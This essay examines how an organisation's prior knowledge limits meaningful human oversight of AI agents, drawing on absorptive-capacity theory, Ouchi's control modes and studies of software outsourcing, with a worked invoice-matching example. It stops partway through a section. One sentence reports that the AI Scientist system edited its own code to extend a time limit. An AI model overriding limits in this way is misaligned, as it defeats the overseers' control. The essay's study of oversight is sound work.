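# Organizational absorptive capacity as a limit on meaningful human oversight of AI agents

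## AI agents at work and what it means to supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Given a goal, it works through the steps itself, where a chatbot would answer and leave them to the user, and it may finish dozens before anyone checks. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, and it usually depends on another company for the agent, or at least for the model inside it. Much of the oversight still falls to the deployer, whose staff have to supervise the agent, notice its failures and deal with them. How well a deployer can do this may depend on what it knew before it adopted the agent.

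### How a goal becomes a payment

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that can act. According to *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, the model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps. The software carries out those steps in other programs, opening files, querying databases or logging in to services. The results, such as an error message or a missing record, go back to the model, which may revise the plan mid-task.

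A hypothetical wholesaler of plumbing parts gives an agent the goal of paying every valid invoice on time. The agent checks the quantities and prices on each invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's receipt for the goods, then posts the entry to the ledger and releases the money. Payments above £10,000 wait until an accounts clerk clicks "approve". Smaller payments go through without a click, a setting called auto-approval.

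Suppose the wholesaler orders 1,200 valves at £40 each, for delivery in instalments. In March 600 valves arrive with an invoice for 600, and the agent pays £24,000. In April only 400 arrive, but the supplier bills for 600 again. The agent searches for a receipt for 600 valves on this order, finds the one from March and matches the new invoice to it. The supplier, price, quantity and order number all agree, and the total billed does not exceed the order, so the wholesaler is about to pay £8,000 for 200 valves it has not received.

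Every search and comparison ran as it should, but the agent chose the wrong receipt, and the wholesaler had left that choice to the agent. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion. They call the room for drift between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Their example from practice is the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

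Better agents will make fewer such mistakes, but Passi and Singh expect these agents to be harder to supervise, because people grow complacent after watching a long run of correct work.

### How far agents have spread

Estimates of how many firms have agents vary considerably between surveys. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent reported scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent. KPMG, another consultancy, reported 62 per cent in September 2026, up from 53 per cent a quarter earlier, but its figure includes organisations that are still building or testing their agents.

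National statistics offices report lower numbers, even for AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The British statistics office, ONS, found that 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, and only a tenth of those described their use as extensive. ONS says survey results differ partly because surveys of senior executives ask whether the firm uses AI anywhere at all, which produces a higher rate. So agents are probably common in large companies but still rare in the small ones that make up most of any country's businesses. Larger businesses were also much more likely to tell ONS that they were unsure how extensively they used AI, which makes that use harder to supervise.

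Much of this work lies outside software. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a summary of the McKinsey data, reports that 11 per cent of respondents are scaling agents in knowledge management, compared with 12 per cent in IT and 10 per cent in software engineering. Manufacturing is lowest at 3 per cent. The AI company Anthropic sampled 1.2 million sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work, in May 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports that a third of them fell under business processes and operations, a category that includes reconciling spreadsheets, and under 9 per cent were software development. The sample covers only one vendor's customers, but an agent that matches invoices would not be unusual among them.

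Anthropic also has data on how much work people hand over to AI. When someone produces a blog post or article in the company's chat product or in Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session for the same kind of output in Claude Code, its programming agent, has a single human prompt. The requests are similar, so people using Claude Code have far fewer chances to notice something odd along the way.

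Firms seem undecided about how much to let AI agents do without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the trade publication VentureBeat. Of the respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56 per cent said that they let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. A drop that large in one month may reflect a difference in who responded as much as any change of mind.

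### Before, during and after the run

Passi and Singh divide supervision into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it runs and auditing after it finishes. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members test agents such as Claude Code on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory differs from an accounts department, and its scientists were evaluating the agents and had the time and inclination to look closely. The findings nevertheless have close parallels in bookkeeping.

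Steering covers the limits a deployer sets and the guidance it gives. The wholesaler can bar the agent from changing suppliers' bank details, and it sets the £10,000 threshold. It can also tell the agent that one receipt may support only one invoice, which would have prevented the April mistake, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance. The biologists argued over how much method to write into their prompts. With a sparse prompt, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions, but a full prompt took the scientist so much work that there was less reason to delegate the task. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt and cost more to run with the full one.

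An agent can produce log entries faster than anyone can read them, so monitoring depends heavily on picking out the few signs that matter. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had such a sign for a task about how fruit flies walk. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. In a walking fly the legs alternate, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in opposite phase, an earlier step has gone wrong. Someone who knows how flies walk can see this at a glance, but the check can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by a single video frame while the plot still looks fine.

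KPMG found that 70 per cent of enterprises use real-time dashboards to assess their AI's performance. A display of invoices processed per hour would count as such a dashboard, but it would have shown nothing unusual in April.

Auditing is the most familiar of these practices, and checking only the final output is its shallowest form. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they discovered that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The March receipt is the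 same sort of error, except that the wholesaler loses money on it.

Going back over the steps is laborious, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a full audit would have meant reading 7,230 words. An agent's own explanation is not a reliable substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An audit of the April invoice would also come only after the supplier had been paid.

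### What the overseer needs

Passi and Singh hold that supervision, whenever it takes place, works only if supervisors know the system well enough, observe enough of what it does, have meaningful control over its behaviour and intervene in time when it fails.

Passi and Singh use "knowledge" chiefly to mean AI-relevant knowledge, which is an understanding of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its settings change. It would help the clerk at the wholesaler to know that an agent that can't find the right record may use one that merely fits. But to judge the April invoice, the clerk also needs domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the work itself. The clerk needs to know that this supplier ships in instalments, and that a receipt can't support another payment once the firm has paid against it. Passi and Singh allow for this when they advise deployers to identify the domain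 expertise needed to judge an agent's work.

Observation means that the clerk can see which receipt the agent chose and open it. If the approval screen shows only a supplier, an amount and the word "matched", expertise won't help the clerk check the match. Control includes the payment threshold and the ban on changing bank details. Intervention is the power to hold the payment while that still makes a difference, so it matters whether the transfer leaves at once or at the end of the day.

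Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a person who cannot tell that something is wrong has no reason to press the pause button. In the agents that Passi and Singh observed, builders nonetheless mostly emphasized intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to market incentives and partly to the fact that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

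### One click, two kinds of oversight

In practice, oversight is meaningful when the people doing it can recognise a wrong action and change the outcome, though laws and regulators use their own wording. A procedure such as an approval step is only nominal oversight if the people carrying it out cannot catch errors.

Suppose two clerks see the same approval screen. One has dealt with the valve supplier for years and has seen the agent pick a convenient record before. The April request looks odd to her because she remembers a smaller delivery. She opens the receipt, sees the March date and holds the payment. Her colleague joined last month from another department. He correctly sees that the quantity, price and order number agree, and clicks "approve". He has followed the procedure, but he will probably take the blame when someone notices that valves are missing. Passi and Singh call people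 in his position "moral crumple zones", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

In a month when every invoice is correct, the two clerks leave identical records because both approve every request. A manager who reads the log cannot tell which kind of oversight the firm has been getting, and staff can truthfully tell an auditor that a person approves large payments. Expertise alone does not make oversight meaningful. If the experienced clerk had no way to open the receipt, or if the money left before she could act, her approval would be as nominal as her colleague's.

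The clerks differed because of what one of them knew before the request appeared. Firms differ in this way too. Innovation researchers use the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. This ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, meaning what the firm already knows that is relevant to the new information. A company with good chemists can use a published chemistry result that means nothing to a competitor without them.

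An agent also brings something into the firm from outside, and the firm's prior knowledge may determine which kind of oversight the agent gets. No study appears to measure a firm's absorptive capacity and the quality of its agent oversight together, so any answer has to be inferred from research on related problems, such as how well people review an agent's work or how companies fared with software they could not judge. Prior knowledge might only partly determine the kind of oversight, because workload could also limit it. For example, the wholesaler might employ an excellent accounts clerk but send her four hundred approvals a day, too many to review carefully.

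## How a firm's existing knowledge governs what it can learn

The idea of absorptive capacity comes from research on innovation. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm must already know a good deal before it can use what others have found out. Economists had long assumed that once a discovery leaks out of the firm that made it, anyone can use it at no cost. Cohen and Levinthal wanted to explain how companies turn outside discoveries into new products and cheaper production, and they did not discuss the supervision of workers or machines. But their argument starts with how individuals learn, and that part could apply to an accounts clerk as easily as to a chemist.

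### Why learning builds on itself

Cohen and Levinthal rely on psychologists who hold that people store a new fact by linking it to concepts they already have. A person with many well-connected concepts can therefore remember new facts and use them later more easily. A word, for example, is a label for a set of ideas, so a person who lacks those ideas can hear the word many times without learning it. People can also memorise something and then fail to use it because they lack the background to make sense of it.

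Some of the evidence comes from students of computer programming. In one experiment, people who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than people learning it as their first programming language, partly because they already understood many programming concepts. Another study found that almost all students wrote new programs by imitating examples, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

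Learning is therefore cumulative and is easiest when the new material is close to what a person already knows, so expertise usually changes in small steps. A brief introduction to a subject does little good. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow's suggestion that learners who stop practising one type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next. A varied background also helps when nobody can tell which field the next useful idea will come from, because it makes a person more likely to know something that connects with that idea.

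Applying findings about how people learn to firms is an argument by analogy, which the experiments on students do not test. Cohen and Levinthal accept that a firm's capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can learn, because it also depends on how knowledge passes between them, and sometimes on a "gatekeeper" who translates difficult outside knowledge for colleagues.

Firms often acquire this capacity as a by-product of their ordinary work. Companies that do their own research are better at using other people's, and a manufacturer that has run a process for years can see what a new machine would change. In the plumbing wholesaler example, the experienced clerk knew that the valve supplier ships in instalments because she had been paying its bills. Firms can also invest in the capacity directly, for example by sending staff on advanced technical courses, or try to hire people who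 have the knowledge, although much of what matters is specific to the firm.

The by-product appears only when the new knowledge is close to the firm's regular work. When it is further away, the firm has to invest in learning it separately. Cohen and Levinthal warn that managers may not think of this investment, and that those who do may be reluctant to take technical staff away from current output. The wholesaler's clerks, for example, probably learned very little about how language models fail from processing invoices.

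### How a firm gets locked out

If learning is cumulative, what a firm can learn today depends on what it chose to learn years ago. Economists call this path dependence. Knowledge a firm builds in one period makes further knowledge in the same field easier to acquire in the next. It also helps the firm judge early results in the field and so predict which technologies will be commercially valuable. Managers then base their investments partly on those predictions.

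In the extreme case, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information from it, however valuable. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout and give two causes. First, a firm that neglected the field early has less knowledge to build on, so it has to spend more to reach any given level of understanding later. Second, its managers formed a view of the field's prospects when the firm stopped investing, and they have no reason to revise that view because they can't tell which new developments are significant. Even if something does change their minds, the firm still has to spend more to catch up.

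Cohen and Levinthal illustrate lockout with examples that don't prove it. They quote Robert Reich, who complained in 1987 that the chemical company Monsanto might have left one kind of silicon manufacturing for good: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on". They also mention the makers of electromechanical calculators, several of which left the industry when calculators became electronic. Lockout would explain those exits, but so might factories and sales networks that no longer suited the product.

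A firm needs some absorptive capacity already to value absorptive capacity correctly. The managers of a locked-out firm may be acting sensibly when they decline to spend money on the field, because it looks unpromising given what they know. Cohen and Levinthal think that some cases of "not invented here", the habit of rejecting outsiders' ideas, arise because the ideas are too far from what the firm knows for anyone there to see their merit.

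Firms with little absorptive capacity also tend to notice problems late. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that these firms watch profits or market share and look for alternatives only when those fall, while more knowledgeable firms measure themselves against what the technology makes possible.

Being behind can also be an advantage, at least for countries. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, review models in which a country far behind the leaders can grow faster than they do, because it makes a bigger leap each time one of its industries catches up. But a country with few skilled workers may be unable to make the leap at all, and skilled people tend to move to places that already have many of them. Some lagging countries catch up and others fall further behind, depending on which effect is stronger. Firms that neglected a field may divide in the same way,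 so lockout is better treated as a possibility than as a certainty.

### The model as an equation

Cohen and Levinthal assume that a firm's research does two jobs. It produces findings of its own, and it enables the firm to use findings from elsewhere. Their 1990 paper presents the model as a diagram, while Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, write out a version that Cohen and Levinthal published in 1989. In their notation, with one more term for the knowledge from outside the industry that appears in the diagram, the model is:

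z = x + γ(x, δ) × (βX + T)

- z is the technical knowledge that the firm can use.
- x is the firm's own research.
- X is the combined research of its rivals.
- β is the share of the rivals' research that spills over, between 0 and 1.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
- δ is the difficulty of learning from outside knowledge.
- γ is absorptive capacity, the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the firm can use. It lies between 0 and 1, rises with x and falls with δ.

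More usable knowledge raises a firm's profits, an effect Leahy and Neary model as lower production costs. Because γ multiplies the bracket, a firm with a γ of zero gets nothing from it, however much its rivals and the universities discover.

Neither the diagram nor the equation specifies how quickly γ rises with the firm's own research. As an example, we can use the simple formula from *Meet Me Halfway but don’t Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001). If a firm can absorb outside knowledge only through effort, γ = ax / (1 + ax), where x is the firm's own research and a is larger the more that research helps it learn from others. Suppose that rivals do 12 units of research, half of which spills over, and that universities add 4 units. The bracketed term in the equation is then 10. If a = 1, the results are as follows.

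| Own research (x) | Absorptive capacity (γ) | Outside knowledge used | Total usable knowledge (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 18 |

The first unit of research gives the firm 6 units of knowledge, 5 of which other people produced. Going from 4 units of research to 9 also adds 6 units of knowledge, but it takes five times as much research, and the firm produces nearly all of that knowledge itself. If firms could use outside knowledge without doing research, as economists had assumed, the firm would start with all 10 units of outside knowledge, and each unit of its own research would add only one more.

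### What happens when learning is harder

Outside knowledge is harder to use when it is complex, when the field moves quickly, when nobody has written it down clearly or when its producers did not have the firm's needs in mind. A firm can learn more easily from a supplier explaining its own machine than from a paper in theoretical physics. Cohen and Levinthal argue that the harder the learning, the more a firm's capacity depends on its own research, and so the more an extra unit of research is worth. If anyone could use outside knowledge without expertise, the firm's own research would add nothing to its capacity. Rivals also get less out of the firm's findings when the learning is hard, which protects the firm.

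Leahy and Neary object that this cannot hold at every level of difficulty. If the knowledge is impossible to absorb, more research won't help, so the value of an extra unit must start to fall before learning becomes that hard. The numerical example behaves this way when learning becomes harder and a drops from 1 to 0.25. A firm's fifth unit of research then brings in 0.56 units of outside knowledge, up from 0.33, but a firm's first unit brings in only 2, down from 5. With this formula, harder learning therefore gives an experienced firm more reason to do research and a beginner less.

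That resembles lockout, but the equation does not include it. The model covers a single period, and lockout requires at least two because an earlier decision must affect a later one.

In Grünfeld's model of two competing firms, the need for absorptive capacity raises research spending only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. When one firm becomes better at learning from the other, the other has less reason to do research, and then there is less to learn. Grünfeld therefore disputes Cohen and Levinthal's conclusion that spillovers can encourage research by requiring a firm to do some of its own to profit from its rivals'.

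### What the regressions found

Cohen and Levinthal tested their predictions on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American manufacturing firms. They tried to explain each unit's research spending between 1975 and 1977, as a percentage of its sales, using a survey of research managers. The managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business and how important various outside sources of knowledge were.

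They had no direct measure of how hard the learning was. Instead they assumed that basic sciences such as physics and chemistry are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic researchers seldom work with a firm's needs in mind. If so, firms should spend more on research where the basic sciences matter more.

The results mostly agreed with their theory. In one of their three estimation methods, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with an increase in research spending of about 0.19 per cent of sales, and each extra point for an applied science with a decrease of 0.08 per cent of sales. The exception was computer science, an applied field whose results resembled those of a basic science. Cohen and Levinthal attributed this to the field's rapid progress. Their theory already included fast progress as a source of difficulty, but they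 applied it to computer science only after seeing the figures.

Research spending also rose most with the importance of universities as a source of knowledge, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. This order matched the prediction, though not every gap was statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industries that could be examined separately, firms spent more on research where spillovers were greater, contrary to the traditional view. That result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the methods.

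All of this evidence is indirect. Firms spent money as they would if research helped them learn and their managers knew it, but Cohen and Levinthal did not observe any firm learning or failing to learn. They also could not test lockout, because their data compared industries at one time and did not follow firms that had left a field.

### Four revisions

The concept spread quickly. By 2009 more than 600 papers had used it, according to *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (Volberda, Foss and Lyles, 2009), and several researchers had broken it into parts and redefined it.

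In 2002 Zahra and George divided absorptive capacity into potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to combine that knowledge with what the firm already does and put it to use. A firm can have plenty of one and little of the other. The wholesaler's IT manager, for example, might read widely about agents that pick the wrong record without the firm changing its payment rules.

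Todorova and Durisin argued in 2007 that people can take in new knowledge when it fits their existing mental frames, but have to change the frames when it doesn't. They treated this change, called transformation, as an alternative to taking the knowledge in, whereas Zahra and George had made it a later step. Todorova and Durisin concluded that the distinction between potential and realised capacity does not hold. They also restored the recognition of value as a separate first stage, because managers often overlook knowledge that their main customers have no current use for.

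Frames matter with agents because old knowledge can fit a new system badly. Suppose the wholesaler's clerks used to work with matching software that either found the exact receipt or reported an error. If they think of the agent as a faster version of that software, they will assume "matched" still means that it found the exact receipt. To learn that the agent may accept a receipt that merely looks right, they would have to give up the comparison. Cohen and Levinthal wrote mostly about how prior knowledge helps learning, and paid less attention to cases like this, where it gets in the way.

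Lane and Lubatkin argued in 1998 that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on which firm it is learning from. They studied research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, treating one partner as the student and the other as the teacher. According to Volberda and colleagues, the study found that partners learned more when they had similar basic scientific knowledge, and that similar organisational practices mattered too. The wholesaler might therefore learn easily from the company that sells its accounting software and hardly at all from an AI developer, even with the same staff.

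The most recent of these revisions, by Song and co-authors in 2018, separates a firm's effort to learn, its existing knowledge base and its process for handling new knowledge. A large training budget is a form of effort, but it does not guarantee that the staff know much yet, or that anyone consults the people who do.

### Criticisms of the concept and its measurement

Lane, Koka and Pathak argued in 2006 that researchers had reified absorptive capacity, treating it as a thing whose existence needs no explanation and leaving their assumptions unstated. This can lead to circular explanations, as when someone blames a firm's failure to learn on low absorptive capacity but has no evidence of it other than the failure. Anyone who blames poor oversight of AI agents on low absorptive capacity could make the same mistake unless they measure the firm's knowledge separately from its oversight.

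The concept is also very broad. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, sort its causes into prior related knowledge and the organisation's internal mechanisms, such as how people communicate and where expertise is located. Each group covers so much that researchers study only a few items, and van den Bosch and colleagues observe that the choice depends particularly on what data are available. Volberda and colleagues found that the focus on prior knowledge had left organisational structure, reward systems and personnel policies with little attention. They add that little is known about the effect of staff turnover. Turnover would presumably matter a great deal if one experienced clerk held most of the relevant knowledge.

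Research spending is a poor measure of what companies know, though it is convenient because they record it. In Cohen and Levinthal's sample, about 24 per cent of firms did no research in at least one year, and many companies outside manufacturing never do any. The wholesaler would score zero, however much its clerks know about valves and suppliers. When a company does spend on research, the amount reflects its effort more than its knowledge.

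The choice of measure also seems to affect the findings. When Zou, Ertug and George combined earlier studies in 2018, they found that absorptive capacity strongly predicted innovation, but the relationship was stronger in studies that measured capacity by survey than in those that used archival data. Surveys may pick up knowledge and routines that archives miss. Managers of successful firms may also overstate how well their firms learn.

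Knott (2008), in *R&D/Returns Causality*, questions whether the link between research spending and its returns is evidence of absorptive capacity. A firm that does half of its industry's research seems to have little to learn from rivals that each do 5 per cent and are probably trying to catch up. Yet statistical tests usually find that firms that do more research benefit more from their rivals' research. Knott's explanation is that firms differ in their underlying ability to get results from research, and that the more able ones spend more because it is more profitable for them. If so, high spending is a sign of ability, and a firm would not become better at learning just by raising its budget.

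## Why the knowledge to learn may also be the knowledge to supervise

Cohen and Levinthal describe absorptive capacity as an ability to "evaluate and utilize" outside knowledge, and an overseer's work is also mostly evaluation. Someone who can recognise a useful outside idea may also be able to recognise an agent's mistake, because both judgements compare something new with what the person already knows. Research on how organisations control work, and on how clients control software projects, tests this idea indirectly.

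### From absorbing to supervising

Each part of absorptive capacity has a rough counterpart in oversight. Recognising the value of outside knowledge corresponds to recognising that an agent's action is wrong. Assimilating it corresponds to diagnosing why the agent took that action, and applying it corresponds to correcting the agent or the limits on what it may do.

When the wholesaler's experienced clerk held the April payment, she had only recognised the error. To diagnose it, she would have to find out why the agent accepted the March receipt. To correct it, someone would have to prevent the agent from using a receipt twice. If the wholesaler stops after recognising the error, it saves £8,000 in April but may face the same mistake in May. If the clerk wrongly blamed the supplier's paperwork, the wholesaler might ask for clearer invoices, and the agent would go on reusing receipts. She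 noticed the error because she knew the supplier, but diagnosing it also takes some AI-relevant knowledge.

Cohen and Levinthal give some support for extending their idea to supervision. They argue that people develop the ability to solve problems much as they develop the ability to learn, by building on related things they already know. Finding out why an agent paid the wrong bill is a problem of this kind. However, their evidence came from studies of learning, not of people checking another's work for faults.

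The comparison is loose in several places. A firm looking for outside ideas can ignore most of them, take a year to see the point of a published result, and still do well from a few good ones. An overseer has to judge every action that comes up for approval, usually by a deadline, and most of those actions are correct. Applying what it learns is also harder for a deployer. A chemical company that understands a published reaction can generally try it, but a deployer that understands an agent's error can often change only the agent's instructions, permissions and thresholds, because another company built the underlying model. A firm may also be quick to see an agent's uses but slow to notice its errors.

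### Controlling the work or controlling the result

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, the management researcher William Ouchi (1979) reasons that a supervisor can monitor only what people do or what results from it. Supervising how people work, or behaviour control, requires the organisation to know which steps lead to a good result. Supervising only the measured results, or outcome control, does not require the organisation to understand the steps, but it does require a measure the organisation can trust.

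An organisation may have both, one or neither. The table gives Ouchi's example for each case and adds a task that the wholesaler might give to an agent.

| Knows how the work produces results | Can measure the results | Control available | Ouchi's example | Agent task at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Behaviour or outcome | Apollo moon programme | Reconciling the ledger with the bank statement |
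| Yes | No | Behaviour | Tin-can plant | Matching invoices to receipts before payment |
| No | Yes | Outcome | Women's fashion boutique | Choosing which online adverts to run |
| No | No | Neither; "ritual and ceremony" | Corporate research laboratory | Writing code for the web shop |

In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. The boutique can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but it can count how many each buyer has to mark down. The Apollo programme could monitor either the steps or the result. It had hundreds of ground controllers watch every step, because finding out only from the result that something had gone wrong was unacceptable.

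The wholesaler's clerks know how to match an invoice, but a wrongly paid invoice looks the same in the ledger as a correct one, so they have to check the matching itself. Anyone there can judge the adverts by counting the orders, even though nobody can say why one advert works better than another. The web shop is difficult to supervise because the wholesaler has no programmer who could follow the agent's code, and the shop may take orders perfectly well for years with a security flaw in it. Such a flaw is a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that passes the visible checks.

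Ouchi mostly treats ignorance of the process as a feature of the work, since nobody could write down the steps to a scientific breakthrough. With agents, the ignorance may be specific to one deployer. A software company could read the web shop's code and control how the agent writes it. Similarly, invoice matching allows behaviour control when the experienced clerk does the checking, but not when her new colleague does, because he does not know what a proper match involves. A firm's existing knowledge can therefore determine which kinds of control it has. This extends Ouchi's argument, but it is the most direct link between prior knowledge and oversight.

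Organisations that can control neither behaviour nor outcomes can still rely on shared values. In Ouchi's example, a research laboratory hires a select few whose long training has taught them the values of their profession, and it encourages seminars, conferences and journal articles that remind them of those values. He calls this clan control and defends such rituals against the charge that they are useless. He argues that a company that can't judge the work can at least choose able and committed people to do it.

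An approval step for the web shop's code would also be a ritual, but without the selection and training that make clan control work. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human behaviour in organisations depends on things like motivation, trust and socialisation, while an agent reviews work because a prompt, a permission or a validation rule requires it. The agent's developer may have trained it to behave well, but the wholesaler had no part in that training and has little means of judging the result. The firm's oversight is nominal if the person who clicks "approve" can neither follow the code nor measure its quality.

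Ouchi's theory fits agents imperfectly because he wanted to explain how people with partly conflicting goals can cooperate, whereas the April payment was a mistake. He also warns that close monitoring offends employees' sense of autonomy and makes them less committed. A deployer can log every step an agent takes without this problem, but may end up with plenty of records and few people who can interpret them.

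### What happened when clients supervised software projects

Like a deployer of AI agents, a client that commissions software depends on others for work it may not understand. Researchers have used Ouchi's categories to study such clients for decades, so there is some evidence on whether a supervisor's knowledge matters.

Laurie Kirsch's early study, *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, surveyed 96 participants in 32 systems development projects. The strength of the link between monitoring developers and behaviour control depended on how much the project's sponsor knew about systems development, roughly as Ouchi's theory suggests.

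Kirsch, Sambamurthy and colleagues (2002), in *Controlling Information Systems Development Projects*, then surveyed 69 pairs of clients and project leaders, expecting the clients to know less about development than the professionals did. Yiran (2016), in *Week 6 Kirsch et al. (2002)_Yiran*, a summary for a university seminar, reports that clients used more outcome control when they could measure outcomes. They relied more on clan control when they could observe the work but did not understand it well. Clients who could observe the work also tended to use behaviour control, supervising how the team did the work, whether or not they understood development. The study had predicted that observation and understanding would interact to produce behaviour control, but it found no such interaction.

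That result counts against the simple version of the argument, that firms lacking the relevant knowledge do not attempt behaviour control. Some of these clients may have been directing work they could not judge. The survey covered only which controls clients used, so it can't show whether those controls caught any problems.

Tiwana and Keil (2007), in *Does peripheral knowledge complement control?*, come closest to joining the two subjects. They wanted to know why some firms keep investing in research in fields they have fully outsourced to specialists. Cohen and Levinthal might have answered that the research helps the firms learn from others. Tiwana and Keil tested whether it also helps them control their suppliers. They called knowledge of the outsourced work "peripheral knowledge" because it lies outside the client's own specialism. In the 59 software outsourcing alliances they examined,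 peripheral knowledge complemented outcome control, meaning that the two worked better together, but did not complement control of the supplier's process.

So knowledge may help a client most in deciding what a good result looks like. One possible reason is that a client with some outside knowledge can write a sensible specification and recognise poor work, but still knows too little to tell a specialist how to do the job. If the wholesaler hired someone who understands software, its acceptance tests for the web shop might improve a lot, even if nobody there could supervise the agent's programming line by line.

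Liu and Wang (2014), in *User liaisons’ perspective on behavior and outcome control in IT projects*, report a similar pattern in 63 completed projects. User representatives with a lot of IT experience exercised more outcome control and less behaviour control. Their outcome control improved how well the project ran. Their behaviour control had no significant effect overall, but it worked better where they could observe the team's behaviour. *Achieving Desired Project Outcomes with Control Modes amidst Technical Uncertainty* recommends outcome and clan control when project members lack experience with the technology. A deployer that lacks this experience can't count on clan control, so it would have to rely on outcome control.

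Adding controls does not necessarily improve supervision. In *Predictors of Formal Control Usage in IT Outsourcing Partnerships*, Rustagi, King and Kirsch studied 138 matched pairs of clients and vendors in eight large outsourcing arrangements. Clients with technical knowledge used formal controls less. They may have needed fewer checks because they knew which ones mattered, but clients who trusted their vendors also used them less.

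*Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects* (Tiwana and Keil, 2009), which compares 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones, is the clearest warning about nominal oversight. Managers tried to use more controls in the outsourced projects, but controls improved performance only in the internal ones. Tiwana and Keil distinguish attempted control from realised control, which is the control a manager succeeds in exercising. They argue that managers attempt control because they fear what a supplier might do, but that their success depends on having the necessary information and social ties.

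*Intra- and inter-organizational controls in outsourcing* (Joy, 2021), which draws on fieldwork at an Indian IT services company, suggests another cause of the gap. A supplier's team answers to both its own managers and the client, and it may modify the controls when their demands conflict. If this explanation is right, better-informed clients would close only part of the gap. An AI agent is also subject to two sets of controls, the developer's training and the deployer's settings, and the deployer's instructions may have less effect than it expects.

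These studies are fairly small and rely mostly on surveys. They measure which controls clients used or how well projects went, not how many errors supervisors caught. They support the view that a client's knowledge affects its control of specialists, though knowledge seems to help more in judging results than in directing the work.

### Why an approval log reveals so little

An approval log records attempts to control an agent. It lists the actions someone reviewed and what they decided, but not how many of the approved actions were wrong.

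A log of approvals is little help in judging how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 30 are wrong. One reviewer catches 20 per cent of the errors and misses 24, while another catches 60 per cent and misses 12. If neither rejects any correct actions, the first approves 99.4 per cent of all actions and the second approves 98.2 per cent. The second reviewer lets through half as many errors, but their approval rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

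Even that difference may disappear. The last two rows of the table change one assumption each.

| Reviewer | Wrong actions in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 20% of errors | 30 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 99.4% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 98.2% |
| Catches 20%, with false alarms | 30 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 98.2% |
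| Catches 60%, with a better agent | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 99.4% |

A manager who sees only a 99.4 per cent approval rate can't tell whether 24 errors got through or 4. A poor reviewer who also refuses 12 correct actions can have the same rate as a good reviewer who refuses no correct ones. The rates can also match when the good reviewer checks a more accurate agent than the poor reviewer does.

In a small sample, chance could also reverse the order of the first two reviewers, since they would refuse an average of only 0.6 and 1.8 actions out of 100. To tell the reviewers apart, the firm has to find out which approved actions were wrong, which requires either someone who can recognise the errors or results that expose them.

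### When checking is easier than doing

An obvious objection is that checking work is often much easier than doing it, and managers routinely supervise specialists whose jobs they could not do. A restaurant owner who cannot cook can still notice when customers send the fish back.

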